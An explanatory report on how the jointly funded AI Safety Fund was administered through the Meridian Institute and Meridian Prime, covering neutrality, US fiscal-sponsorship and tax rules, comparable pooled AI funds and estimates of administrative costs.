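# Neutral intermediaries that administer jointly funded AI safety grants

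## Who is involved when several funders share one AI safety fund

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some of its funding comes from AI companies and private foundations. Sometimes several of these funders pay into one fund instead of each running its own grant programme. They often hire an outside organisation to hold the money, invite applications, sign contracts with researchers and keep track of the projects.

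In a pooled fund, several funders contribute money that is spent under one set of rules. A funder can be a company, foundation or person. The administrator is the organisation that runs the fund for them, and a grantee is a researcher or institution that receives a grant. Funders commonly describe the administrator as neutral or independent, but both words need explaining.

### The AI Safety Fund

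Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four developers of large AI models, announced the AI Safety Fund (AISF) on 25 October 2023. They had set up the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry association for the safe and responsible use of advanced models, that July, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. The joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), put the initial commitment at over $10 million and listed four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Estonian billionaire Jaan Tallinn.

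Not all of this money had been formally committed when the fund was announced. According to a footnote in the announcement, the Packard Foundation only intended to contribute. Later pages, among them Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, list Packard without that caveat and name Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, instead of Eric Schmidt. The companies also expected further partners to add to the total, but the FMF still gave the figure as over $10 million in December 2025. The announcement doesn't break the total down by funder, so it doesn't show whether the companies or the philanthropists supplied most of the money. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile compiled from tax records, lists $1 million from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, marked for the AISF.

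The fund was to support independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups anywhere in the world. Its initial focus was testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the announcement highlighted evaluation and red teaming. Evaluation means measuring what a model can do, including anything dangerous. Red teaming means probing a system in a structured way, much as an adversary might, to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or weaknesses in its infrastructure.

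In a later call for applications, *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* (2024), the AI Safety Fund asked for evaluations that included benchmarks and uplift studies. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they can measure abilities such as finding and exploiting a previously unreported security hole. Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task alone with people who attempt it with an AI system's help, to measure how much the system adds.

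Some funders gave to the AISF as philanthropy, while the companies were partly fulfilling a public pledge. Earlier in 2023 they had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to make it easier for outsiders to discover and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The announcement presents the fund as an important part of keeping that commitment.

The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 update *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This narrowed the research considerably, because even fully independent grantees could not use the money to study models that companies were still developing in-house.

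### Meridian before the fund

The companies chose the Meridian Institute, which was not an AI organisation, to administer the fund. According to Meridian Institute's *About Meridian*, five partners founded it in 1997 in Dillon, Colorado, to work on conflicts over land, air and water. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, was the first chair of its board. Meridian later moved into climate, farming, health, oceans and technology. Throughout, its service was to bring the parties to a public dispute together and help them reach an agreement they could all carry out. Its chief executive, Todd Barker, had learned this work as a mediator on the clean-up of Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant. His biography, Gund Institute for Environment's *Todd Barker*, calls Meridian "a trusted third party".

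Meridian also had experience working for groups of funders. Hewlett Foundation's *Meridian Institute* records a grant for a farm-policy initiative that a group of large foundations, including Gates, Rockefeller, Packard and Ford, agreed on in June 2010 and planned to run for eight years. Packard paid Meridian $345,000 over two grants to coordinate a group of funders active in Indonesian seas, and Packard Foundation's *Meridian Institute* lists 22 grants to the organisation totalling $3.3 million. That experience probably mattered more in 2023 than any knowledge of language models would have. Packard, one of the AISF's named funders, had therefore been paying the fund's administrator for other work for years.

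The name "Meridian" refers to two legal bodies. The companies' announcement said that the Meridian Institute would administer the fund. A day later, Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said that Meridian Prime would do so. Meridian Prime was a related non-profit formed in 2022, and Barker was its president too. It was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. *Sponsored Programs*, by Aspen Global Change Institute, itself a fiscal sponsor, explains that many worthwhile initiatives need a sponsor because they lack both the tax status to accept charitable gifts and the staff to administer them.

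The difference between the two Meridians matters mainly for the money. Meridian Prime's final tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, lists among its activities "a donor collaborative fund to further AI safety". At the start of its last financial year, it held $11.1 million in restricted funds, which a charity may spend only on the purpose they were given for. That money may not all have been the AISF's, since Impala, another compiler of charity data, also names the Rockefeller Foundation and the New Tamarind Foundation as donors to Meridian Prime. The return shows no salaries, even for the previous year, when Meridian Prime received $13.1 million, so the people who ran the fund day to day were presumably on the Institute's payroll.

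Meridian Prime was the name applicants saw. The University of California, Santa Cruz's *Open call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund awards* (2024), which passed the fund's invitation on to the university's researchers, lists Meridian Prime as the "Funder", although in the sense used here the funders were the companies and their partners.

### The path of one dollar

The funders pool their money, so nobody can say whose dollar paid for which experiment. But the records are good enough to trace the path of a typical dollar.

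It starts at OpenAI, whose non-profit arm gave away $7.5 million in 2024. The largest single grant was $1 million to the AISF, as AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring* reports, and Kindora, a compiler of tax filings, has Meridian Prime as the recipient. Once the dollar arrived there, it was no longer OpenAI's. Meridian Prime owned it, subject to the restriction that it go to AI safety research. (A donor-advised fund works on a similar legal footing: the donor gives the money to a charity for good, keeps an account there in name, and may recommend grants from it.)

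The money was then held until there was a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply that sets out the subject, limits, criteria and deadline. In late 2024 the AISF issued several calls, on subjects including biosecurity. The California Institute of Technology applied with BioSentinel, a project on the AI-driven detection of biological threats. It became one of 11 grantees chosen from over 100 proposals, who together received more than $5 million. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, made the award public in December 2025, after Meridian had closed. At the university, grant money pays for researchers' time, computing or laboratory supplies.

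### Holding, choosing, supervising

Running a shared fund involves holding the money, choosing the grantees and supervising the grants. One intermediary may do all three jobs, but they require different skills and carry different kinds of power.

Holding the money takes no knowledge of AI, so a firm of environmental mediators could plausibly hold an AI fund. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains that a fiscal sponsor handles tax filings and financial reports, gives the project a legal home that can accept grants, and collects an administrative fee. The practice goes back to at least 1959, when a health research institute in Boston adopted it, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise* notes that people now use it to pool resources as well as to start new projects. The holder's main power is to refuse payments that would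 break the restriction on the money. It does not decide which research is worth doing.

Choosing grantees takes expertise and carries most of the influence over the research. An intermediary that chooses the grantees as well as paying them is a regranting body. It is hard to tell whether Meridian was one. According to the announcement, an advisory committee of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience would "support" its work. The FMF did not say who the members were or how many there would be, as a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation pointed out at the time. "Support" could mean anything from giving a second opinion to making decisions that Meridian only formally approved. If Meridian's staff made the final decisions, they were regranting the companies' money on their own judgement. If the committee made them, people from the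 companies had a direct part in choosing who would test the companies' products.

Supervision begins when the contract takes effect. The supervisor reads progress reports, releases or withholds the next instalment, and approves changes of plan. It usually learns of results before the public does, which makes the job sensitive. The AISF's April 2024 update promised that research outcomes would be publicly available on the fund's website. It also gave the advisory committee a say in further opportunities to share the work, so the committee's role continued after the grants were awarded.

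Announcements of pooled funds seldom distinguish between these jobs. Humanity AI is a $500 million initiative by ten foundations, again including Packard. Granted AI describes it as running through a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. "Manages", like "administers", could mean either bookkeeping alone or choosing every grantee, and the only way to find out is to ask about each job separately.

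### What "neutral" can mean

In mediation, "neutral" has a fairly settled meaning. The mediator doesn't favor any party, and the parties normally have to accept the mediator before talks can start. Give Freely, a charity directory, uses the word this way to describe Meridian's meeting facilitation. In a research fund, the funders choose the administrator, and the grantees have no say because nobody knows yet who they will be. A reputation for treating disputants fairly only partly applies to this role, where "neutral" can refer to ownership, instructions or results.

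One test of an administrator's neutrality is whether any funder owns or controls it. Meridian Prime seems to have passed. Its tax return lists eight voting directors, all as independent, and describes a conflict-of-interest policy that required directors to declare relevant relationships and abstain from related votes. The FMF, which has run the fund since 2025, fails this test because it was founded by the companies that paid into the fund.

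Freedom from instructions is a matter of degree. Every funder at least specifies what the money is for, and a charity that ignored that purpose would be breaking its word. Beyond that, funders differ in how much direction they give. An earlier version of the fund's page, also titled Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, stated that Meridian Prime administered the fund independently, and then that the fund's mission was "aligned with the mandate of the Frontier Model Forum". Meridian's own notice described working in partnership with the FMF and drawing on its member companies' expertise. This doesn't prove that anyone at a company told Meridian whom to fund, but it does suggest that the companies were in close contact with Meridian throughout. An administrator without its own AI specialists would have had trouble avoiding that contact even if it had wanted to.

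Neutrality also requires indifference to results. If a grantee shows that one company's model makes amateurs markedly better at breaking into computer networks, that company may have to delay a product or answer to a regulator, while its competitors may be pleased. Meridian sold no AI models, so it had no such stake in the findings. But it depended on contracts and grants, and Meridian Institute (2025) named a shrinking pipeline of work as one cause of the financial crisis that closed it. An organisation in that position has some interest in keeping its funders satisfied, whatever the research finds.

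An intermediary can have one of these qualities and lack the others. A fiscal sponsor that pays whomever the funders name is not owned by them, but it has no say in who receives the grants. An industry association that belongs to the funders could bind itself to accept an outside panel's decision on every award. A regranting body with no corporate ties and complete discretion may still hold strong views on how dangerous AI is, and those views may influence which results it hopes to see.

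Not everyone considers distance from the funders an advantage. When Meridian closed and the AI Safety Fund needed a new manager, a notice on the fund's home page recommended the FMF for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". Such a connection can give a manager technical knowledge and a sense of which problems are urgent, both of which Meridian had to get from others. But those developers also make the models that the grantees are testing.

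## Why coalitions hire an outside administrator

The companies behind the AISF named Meridian to run it but did not explain why they had hired an outside administrator. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* covers the choice in a single sentence. Most of the likely reasons are therefore inferences from the funders' actions, the fund's statements to applicants and how similar coalitions have handled their money.

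### Rivalry and competition law

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sell competing models. If one of them had run the fund, its staff would have read proposals for testing the other three companies' products, and later the progress reports, before those companies saw them. The other three would probably have refused that arrangement, though this is an inference because the announcement doesn't mention it.

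Rivalry also explains only why no single company took charge. The four already jointly controlled the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Representatives of the member companies make up its board, according to the FMF's *Our mission*, and each voting member can appoint one director, according to its first tax return, which Siviq reproduces. The companies could have placed the fund there in 2023, as they did in 2025. The philanthropic partners had more reason to object, because they had no seats on that board.

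Competition law may have given the companies another reason for caution. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision about research could break it, for instance if the companies agreed not to study an expensive safety problem. They might also reveal their release plans while discussing which models to test. An administrator can collect each company's views separately and then decide alone.

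This reason is also inferred, and the evidence for it is weak. Experts from AI companies were going to sit on Meridian's advisory committee, so hiring Meridian didn't keep competitors out of the same discussions. The companies also met in the FMF's working groups. In March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. They evidently thought they could manage the legal risk of talking to each other without an outsider in between. (The FMF spent $202,278 on legal fees in its first year, about a fifth of its total spending, but the tax return doesn't show what the lawyers worked on.)

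### Staff and grant systems

There is much better evidence for a practical reason: the FMF had almost no staff to run a fund. It announced its first executive director, Chris Meserole, on the same day as the AISF. The return shows that he started in October 2023 and that the next employee arrived in March 2024. Membership dues brought in $2 million in the year to June 2024, less than a fifth of the money in the fund. The FMF paid no grants itself that year and said it had spent the year developing its governing documents and policies.

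Meserole was the FMF's only employee until March 2024, a month before Meridian was ready to award the first AISF grants. The FMF would have struggled to prepare those grants by itself. The funders didn't publicly give this as their reason for hiring Meridian, but the dates strongly suggest it was. The member companies had their own lawyers, accountants and researchers, but using them would have put one company's employees in charge of the others' money or required a joint team that someone still had to manage.

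OpenAI explained a similar choice in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund was created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI cited UK AISI's existing grantmaking pipeline, its large pool of expert-reviewed proposals and its experience with research funding. OpenAI's money could go straight to more projects in the current round. UK AISI also leads the programme, so its role is broader than that of a hired administrator.

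### Trust and tax

Researchers may hesitate to take money from a company whose product they are about to criticise, and readers may discount a favourable result that the company paid for. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* addressed at least the first worry by telling applicants that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders would not rule out a proposal.

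These assurances suggest that trust was one reason for hiring Meridian, but they show only that the fund wanted applicants to regard it as independent. A contract with an outside administrator doesn't guarantee such independence in practice.

An administrator independent of the companies may also choose better research. OpenAI argued that AI developers have no particular advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that independent teams should pursue ideas that may not fit any one organization's roadmap. OpenAI was making a case for supporting outside research, but its argument is also a decent reason to let someone else select that research, since a company choosing grantees by itself would probably favor work that resembles its own.

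Tax rules probably mattered to the philanthropic partners that are foundations, such as Packard and McGovern, though this is inferred from the tax categories. The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US category for business associations, while charities fall under section 501(c)(3). A private foundation can give to a business association for charitable purposes, but it must then do extra checks on how the association uses the money. A grant to a charity such as Meridian Prime is simpler. The companies did not have this difficulty, since they were already paying dues to the FMF.

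### Counting the agreements

An administrator also saves paperwork. The AISF had eight original funders (four companies, two foundations and two individuals), and its second round had 11 grantees. If every funder had signed a separate agreement with every grantee, there would have been 88 agreements (8 × 11). With an administrator, each funder and each grantee signs one agreement, for a total of 19 (8 + 11).

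An outside administrator can spare a grantee from contracting with each funder separately. According to the FMF's annual report, the second round totaled more than $5.2 million, or roughly $470,000 per award. If eight funders split an award equally and contracted separately, the grantee would have eight contracts of just under $60,000 each for a single project. Each could have different reporting dates and publication terms.

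A coalition of *n* funders and *m* grantees needs *n* × *m* agreements without an administrator and *n* + *m* with one. Two funders and two grantees need four either way, and a funder acting alone needs one more with an administrator than without. The difference grows quickly as coalitions get larger. The AISF, with eight funders, made 23 awards over two rounds, 12 of them in the first. If every award needed its own agreements, the total would be 184 (8 × 23) without an administrator and 31 (8 + 23) with one.

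The figure of 88 agreements is a worst case, and the funders had simpler options without Meridian. They could have divided the projects among themselves, with one funder for each, and signed only 11 agreements. This would have meant giving up the pooled fund, but every project would still have been funded. Or seven funders could have paid the eighth, which would then have signed with the grantees, making 7 + 11 = 18 agreements, one fewer than with Meridian. The arithmetic therefore supports using an intermediary, but rivalry, trust and the lack of staff better explain why the funders chose an outsider.

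The number of agreements also doesn't show how difficult each one is. The hardest is likely to be the one among the funders, who have to settle the scope of the research, how much each will pay, who selects the grantees and what happens to leftover money. Eight funders form 28 pairs, and any pair may disagree. An administrator can chair the negotiations, but the funders still have to agree. Someone also has to read more than 100 proposals, however few contracts follow.

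The Alignment Project is less fully pooled. Applicants apply once, through a single government portal, but if they succeed, their institution signs its agreement with "the funder(s)", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Only certain funders accept applications from for-profit companies, and some may add their own scoring to the five shared criteria. This gives the funders more control but makes the rules less predictable for applicants.

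### Running a separate programme or founding a charity

A company can avoid negotiating with its competitors by running a separate programme. In December 2023, less than two months after the AISF was announced, OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for research on the safety of AI systems more capable than people. It did so in partnership with Eric Schmidt, who was also backing the AISF. OpenAI didn't have to agree the topic and deadlines with the other AI companies. But the programme was closely tied to OpenAI's own plans, and the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024.

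A funder that sells no AI models has less need for an outside administrator. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, issued its own *Request for Proposals* for technical research. It already employed grantmakers, and a grantee testing a commercial model would not be testing its funder's product.

The AISF's funders could also have founded a new charity, which would have given the fund its own board and an administrator with no other clients. The charity would have needed tax-exempt status, staff, accounts and policies before it could pay anyone. The FMF's first year is a rough guide to the effort involved, although the FMF is not a charity. It added a second employee five months after its director, and it spent just over $1 million without making a grant. A similar start would have been expensive for a $10 million fund, but more reasonable for one meant to last decades.

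### Recent arrangements

OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project involved a hired intermediary as well as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reported that the grant was being administered by Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that runs research funds for donors. OpenAI said only that Renaissance was "supporting the grant's administration". UK AISI also lists Renaissance among the partners that joined the coalition at the same time as OpenAI.

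None of them specifies whether Renaissance holds the money, signs agreements or only helps with reporting. It presumably doesn't choose the projects, since OpenAI promised that its gift would not change the existing selection process. The gift was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's £27 million.

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten foundations that wants people to have more say in how AI develops. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors as the coalition's fiscal sponsor, the manager of its pooled fund and the employer of its small staff, starting with an executive director. Large foundations already have their own grantmaking staff, but the coalition may have needed somebody to work for all ten. The announcement doesn't give this as the reason for hiring Rockefeller, but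 it fits the roles described.

Some of the $500 million bypasses Rockefeller, because the foundations also make "aligned grants" from their own budgets to serve the shared aims. MacArthur announced $10 million of these in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. The coalition thus combines a pooled fund with the simpler method of dividing up the work. It is less clear who makes the final decisions about the pooled money. MacArthur wrote that Humanity AI would make those grants, while Omidyar Network, another member, wrote that Rockefeller would.

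AI Forge, a US government programme for university research, separates administration from selection much more clearly. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it to study how to understand AI systems, control them and protect them from attack. Both NSF and DARPA's *AI Forge* say that a non-profit will administer the forum that funds and manages the projects, but neither names the non-profit. GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, identifies Riverside Research as the administrator in *About AI Forge*.

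Riverside posts each call to the member universities and passes their submissions to a Governing Council. The council decides which teams may present their ideas in person and then selects the winners. Riverside notifies the applicants and negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Projects last 12 months, and the first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million.

AI Forge has 13 government sponsors and 129 participating institutions, according to GovSignals, so the paperwork alone could justify an administrator. Commercial rivalry between funders and suspicion of company money can't explain the choice, because the listed sponsors are all public bodies. AI Forge is therefore evidence that coalitions want administrators for practical reasons even when the funders don't compete in a market.

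### Costs, delays and missing expertise

An administrator's fee leaves less money for research. Funders who do the work themselves also have costs, though these may be harder to see. According to the FMF's annual report, administration made up 42% of its spending in its 2024 financial year and 35% in 2025. Those shares show that keeping the work within the industry costs money, but they cover the running of a small, new association, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of managing a grant.

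Delay matters more when the subject changes quickly. The companies promised a call for proposals within a few months of October 2023. The first awards came about six months later and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, went to researchers the fund had approached, without an open competition. The next call closed in January 2025, according to the fund's page, but the Forum did not award those grants until November. Meridian announced its closure during that wait, so ordinary administration doesn't explain all of the delay.

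The Alignment Project moved faster, taking about five months compared with ten for the AISF's second round. Initial applications were due on 10 September 2025, and UK AISI was announcing its first 60 awards by the time OpenAI joined in February 2026. A long wait is especially a problem for AISF grantees because the fund pays only for research on deployed models, and a company may have replaced the model in the proposal before the money arrives.

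A generalist administrator may also know too little about AI. The Meridian Institute's staff could run an orderly process, but judging whether a proposed test would measure a dangerous ability takes technical knowledge. Meridian's plan to rely on the companies' experts was practical, but it weakens the case for hiring an outsider to gain researchers' trust.

UK AISI assigns one of its own researchers to each shortlisted applicant for about three weeks to help improve the proposal. It then keeps that researcher off the final assessment panel so that nobody judges a project they helped shape. AI Forge leaves selection to its Governing Council, so Riverside's staff don't have to judge the science, but they also have no say in which projects win.

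## Who legally holds the money, and what administration costs

An administrator can either own the money it pays out or process payments from an account that still belongs to the funders. The owner can refuse a payment and has to account for the money to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Grantees may not notice the difference, since they receive the same award letter and bank transfer either way.

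### Five legal arrangements

Most American discussions of fiscal sponsorship use labels from lawyer Gregory Colvin's 1993 book *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways to Do It Right*, which sorted the practice into lettered models. Models A and C are the most common.

In Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, though it may have its own name, website and director. The sponsor employs the director and is liable for the project's debts. Humanity AI seems close to this model, because Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors employs its staff as well as managing its pooled fund.

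In Model C, which Colvin called the "pre-approved grant relationship", the project is a separate organisation, often a new one that the IRS has not yet recognised as a charity. The sponsor's board first decides that the project serves the sponsor's charitable purposes. Donors then give to the sponsor, which usually deducts a fee and grants the rest to the project. The project hires its own staff and files its own tax returns.

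With a donor-advised fund, donors recommend grants from an account that the charity owns. On Form 990, the annual return for US charities, charities report whether they have told these donors in writing that the assets are under the charity's "exclusive legal control". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* includes this wording, although its non-profit reported having no such funds. A donor-advised fund would have suited the AISF badly because its calls were open to independent researchers, and the law penalises charities that pay individuals from such funds.

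A funder can also make a restricted grant to a charity that regrants the money. In this case, there may be no sponsored project. The charity runs the grant programme as its own activity, and the restriction limits what it can support.

Under a plain service contract, the funder keeps the money and pays a firm to run the call for proposals, organise reviewers and prepare the paperwork. The firm may do nearly all the work, but the funder legally makes every grant. This is simple for a single funder, but several funders would each have to pay their share of every grant, or one would have to hold the others' money.

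| Arrangement | Who owns the money | Who may refuse a grant | Who employs the staff | Who answers to the IRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A: project inside the sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor, for everything the project does |
| Model C: pre-approved grants | Sponsor, until it pays the project | Sponsor | Project | Sponsor for its grants, project for its own activities |
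| Donor-advised fund | Charity holding the account | Charity, even if the donor recommends the grant | Charity | Charity |
| Restricted grant to a regranting charity | Charity, within the restriction | Charity | Charity, or another body it pays for staff | Charity for its regrants; a foundation also reports its original grant |
| Service contract | Funder, until it pays the grantee | Funder | Administrator | Funder for the grants, administrator for its fee |

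Ownership also matters if the holder becomes insolvent. In ordinary times, its main effect is on who can say no.

### Why a sponsor must keep discretion and control

A US taxpayer can usually deduct a gift to a charity from taxable income, but not a gift to a new project without charitable status. If a charity could forward donations to whomever the donors named, any project could receive deductible gifts through it. The IRS therefore looks at who really received the gift.

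The IRS developed this approach in revenue rulings, which are published opinions on how tax law applies to a given set of facts. Revenue Ruling 63-252, from 1963, held that donors could not deduct gifts to an American charity that was merely a conduit for a foreign organisation. Three years later, Revenue Ruling 66-79 allowed the deduction where the charity's board had reviewed and approved the foreign project, controlled the money and could withdraw its approval.

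Under Revenue Ruling 68-489, a charity can fund organisations that are not charities without losing its own tax exemption. It must retain "control and discretion" over the money and keep records showing that the recipients spent it on charitable purposes.

Suppose an AI company gives a sponsor $1 million and suggests a particular laboratory. The sponsor reads the proposal, decides the work is charitable and worthwhile, and pays the laboratory. This is normally fine if the sponsor was free to decline. If it had promised to pay whichever laboratory the company named, the IRS could treat the money as a direct gift from the company to the laboratory. The company might then lose its tax deduction, and a sponsor that regularly made such promises would risk its tax exemption.

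A funder therefore can't safely claim to have given money to a charity while keeping a binding right to pick each recipient. This gives the sponsor some independence. It can respectably refuse an instruction by telling the funder that obeying would endanger the gift's tax treatment.

That independence is limited. Funders may define the purpose narrowly and give advice, which can be very influential. Charities that hold donor-advised funds have full legal control over the money, but they follow nearly all of their donors' recommendations for grants to eligible recipients. A sponsor's discretion can also work against researchers, since it allows the sponsor to turn down a company's critics as well as its favourite laboratory.

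### What expenditure responsibility requires

A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company, while a public charity usually has a broader base of support. Section 4945 of the US tax code generally requires a private foundation to exercise "expenditure responsibility" over grants to organisations that aren't public charities.

The foundation must look into the recipient before paying. It also needs a written agreement that states the grant's purpose, bars certain political uses and requires the recipient to repay anything it misspends. The recipient must report on its spending, and the foundation must report the grant to the IRS. A recipient that is not a charity must also keep the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes. A foundation that neglects these duties owes a tax of 20% of the grant, and much more if it fails to correct the problem. Managers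 who knowingly approved the grant can owe tax too.

The Packard Foundation would have faced these extra checks if it had given its share of the AISF to the FMF. They don't normally apply to a grant to a public charity, and the charity directory Holdings lists Meridian Prime as a public charity, with an IRS ruling from May 2022.

The exemption applies only if the foundation does not earmark its grant to the charity for a named later recipient and has no agreement that lets the foundation choose one. The foundation may expect certain researchers to benefit, but the charity must control the selection and make it independently of the foundation.

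The condition on foundation grants is a firmer guarantee than the word "independently" on a fund's website, but it covered only some of the AISF's funders. The four AI companies are not private foundations, and neither was OpenAI's non-profit, according to its tax return. The condition therefore did not prevent Meridian from giving the companies' experts a say in its choices. The more general requirement of discretion and control still applied, but it allows a charity to take advice from almost anyone.

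### Meridian Prime's accounts

Meridian Prime belonged to a group of three organisations. The Meridian Institute was by far the largest, with an operating budget of about $38.6 million in 2024, according to Impala. The third was an advocacy organisation formed in 2007 as a 501(c)(4), a tax category that gives non-profits more freedom to lobby than charities have. Its tax return appears in Siviq's *Meridian Implementation Fund*. Cause IQ lists Meridian Prime as a subordinate of the advocacy organisation, although Meridian Prime was a 501(c)(3) charity.

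Meridian Prime was almost inactive before the AISF. Cause IQ lists only "postcard" returns for it, which are short electronic notices for organisations with very little income. Meridian Prime then received $12.9 million in contributions in the year to September 2024, according to figures Siviq reproduces from the organisation's final return.

The return also suggests that the AISF was more like a programme that Meridian Prime owned and financed with restricted gifts than a Model A or Model C project, even though Meridian Prime was a fiscal sponsor. Meridian Prime recorded its $11.1 million in restricted funds as its own assets, reported nothing held in escrow for others, and answered "no" to the question about donor-advised funds. It listed the AISF separately from its "fiscal donorship services", which presumably means fiscal sponsorship.

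Meridian Prime could eventually have lost its status as a public charity and become a private foundation. It was still in its first five years, when a new charity doesn't have to pass the usual test of public support. That test counts little or none of the money from very large donors, and eight funders supplied most or all of the AISF, so Meridian Prime might have failed it without many other supporters. As a private foundation, it would have had to exercise expenditure responsibility over grants to organizations that weren't public charities. An established sponsor with hundreds of donors is less likely to have this problem.

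The AISF probably accounted for most of the $11.1 million, but the return doesn't give its exact share, and Meridian Prime had other donors. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, gave $1 million for "general support", according to Cause IQ. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Meridian Prime Inc* records $211,582 for work on financing food systems, beginning in November 2024.

Meridian Prime, the charity that legally made the AISF's grants, may have managed without salaried staff in the same way as the Implementation Fund. According to its return, the Implementation Fund had no employees, and its officers spent about five hours a week on it and 40 on related organisations, which paid their salaries. If Meridian Prime bought staff time from the Institute in a similar way, it depended on another organisation for everyone who handled the grants.

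Meridian's fee doesn't appear in this return, the calls for proposals, or the FMF's annual report. It can't be worked out from the expenses either. Meridian Prime spent $1.89 million in the year to September 2024 and reported none of it as grants, even though the AISF began making awards that spring. Meridian Prime may have classed research payments as ordinary expenses, or paid them later.

A rough estimate is possible from the money that came in and went out:

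- Meridian Prime reported income of $13.1 million in the year to September 2024, including $238,234 from investments, and no income in its final year.
- It transferred $8.17 million to other organisations when it closed, of which $7.55 million went to the FMF.
- That leaves $4.93 million. The Frontier Model Forum put the first round of AISF grants at $4 million, so about $0.93 million remains.

On a fund of $10 million to $12 million, $0.93 million is 8% to 9%. That amount would have had to cover Meridian's administration and all of Meridian Prime's other projects, so the fee may have been lower. It could also have been higher, because some first-round grants may still have been unpaid at the closure. The money for those grants would then have been part of the transfer to the FMF. The $8.17 million also includes $413,674 to the Meridian Institute, which the return describes only as a "transfer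 of cash". This may have paid for staff time, in which case it should count as an administrative cost.

The final return is too unreliable to calculate from. It shows no income or expenses for a year in which Meridian Prime was still operating, and Rockefeller's grant is missing from reported income unless Meridian Prime recorded it the year before. Meridian Prime explained that it had lost key financial staff and access to its accounting system during the closure. An estimated rate of 8% to 9% is therefore plausible but undocumented.

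### Sponsors of AI safety projects

Grantees may need a fiscal sponsor too, because many research groups start as a few people without a company or a payroll. The sponsor accepts their grants and can also employ them, buy insurance and sign contracts, while they decide what to study.

Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, has hosted several groups in this way. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, began as one of its sponsored projects in 2023. A host whose researchers understand the field may be better able to judge a project's plans, but it may also compete for the same grants as the projects it hosts.

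The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has mainly helped research groups at universities. These groups already belong to a legal entity, but universities can be slow to hire an engineer or buy computing time, and BERI can do this for the groups. Open Philanthropy lists a $30,000 grant to BERI for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, a university research team. Whether BERI was a conduit depends on whether it had made its own decision to support the group and could have refused, and naming the beneficiary doesn't settle that by itself.

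Ashgro has specialised in sponsoring AI safety projects, while Players Philanthropy Fund sponsors charitable projects in many fields. A specialist is more likely to know the funders and the usual problems, such as how to pay for large amounts of computing. A generalist's income depends less on a single field, so it may be steadier if AI safety funding falls.

Sponsors raise their fees, stop accepting projects or narrow their services, so an old client list is poor evidence of what they offer now. Fees are also hard to compare. A sponsor that charges a low percentage may bill separately for payroll, legal advice or foreign payments, which a more expensive sponsor may include. Model A generally costs the sponsor more than Model C because the sponsor takes on the project's employees and liabilities.

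### How much of $10 million reaches research

Administration takes a share of a pooled fund before the grantees receive anything. The grantees' hosts, usually universities or non-profits, then take overhead for shared costs such as buildings, accounting and ethics review. If *F* is the size of the fund, *a* the administrator's fee as a share of the fund, and *o* the overhead as a share of direct research costs, the amount left for direct research is

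*F* × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *o*).

If a $10 million fund pays an assumed administration fee of 10%, the administrator receives $1 million and $9 million is left for grants. The hosts add overhead, assumed here to be 15%, to the direct costs rather than taking it out of the whole grant. Dividing $9 million by 1.15 therefore gives about $7.83 million for research, which leaves about $1.17 million for overhead.

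Foresight Institute, which funds AI safety research, has a documented overhead rate. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) limits overhead to 10% of direct research costs and requires it to support the funded work directly. At that rate, the same $9 million would pay for $8.18 million of research, about $360,000 more. US universities often negotiate much higher rates for federal grants, sometimes above 50%, though many accept less from charities.

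| Administrator's fee | 10% overhead | 15% overhead | 50% overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $8.64 million | $8.26 million | $6.33 million |
| 10% | $8.18 million | $7.83 million | $6.00 million |

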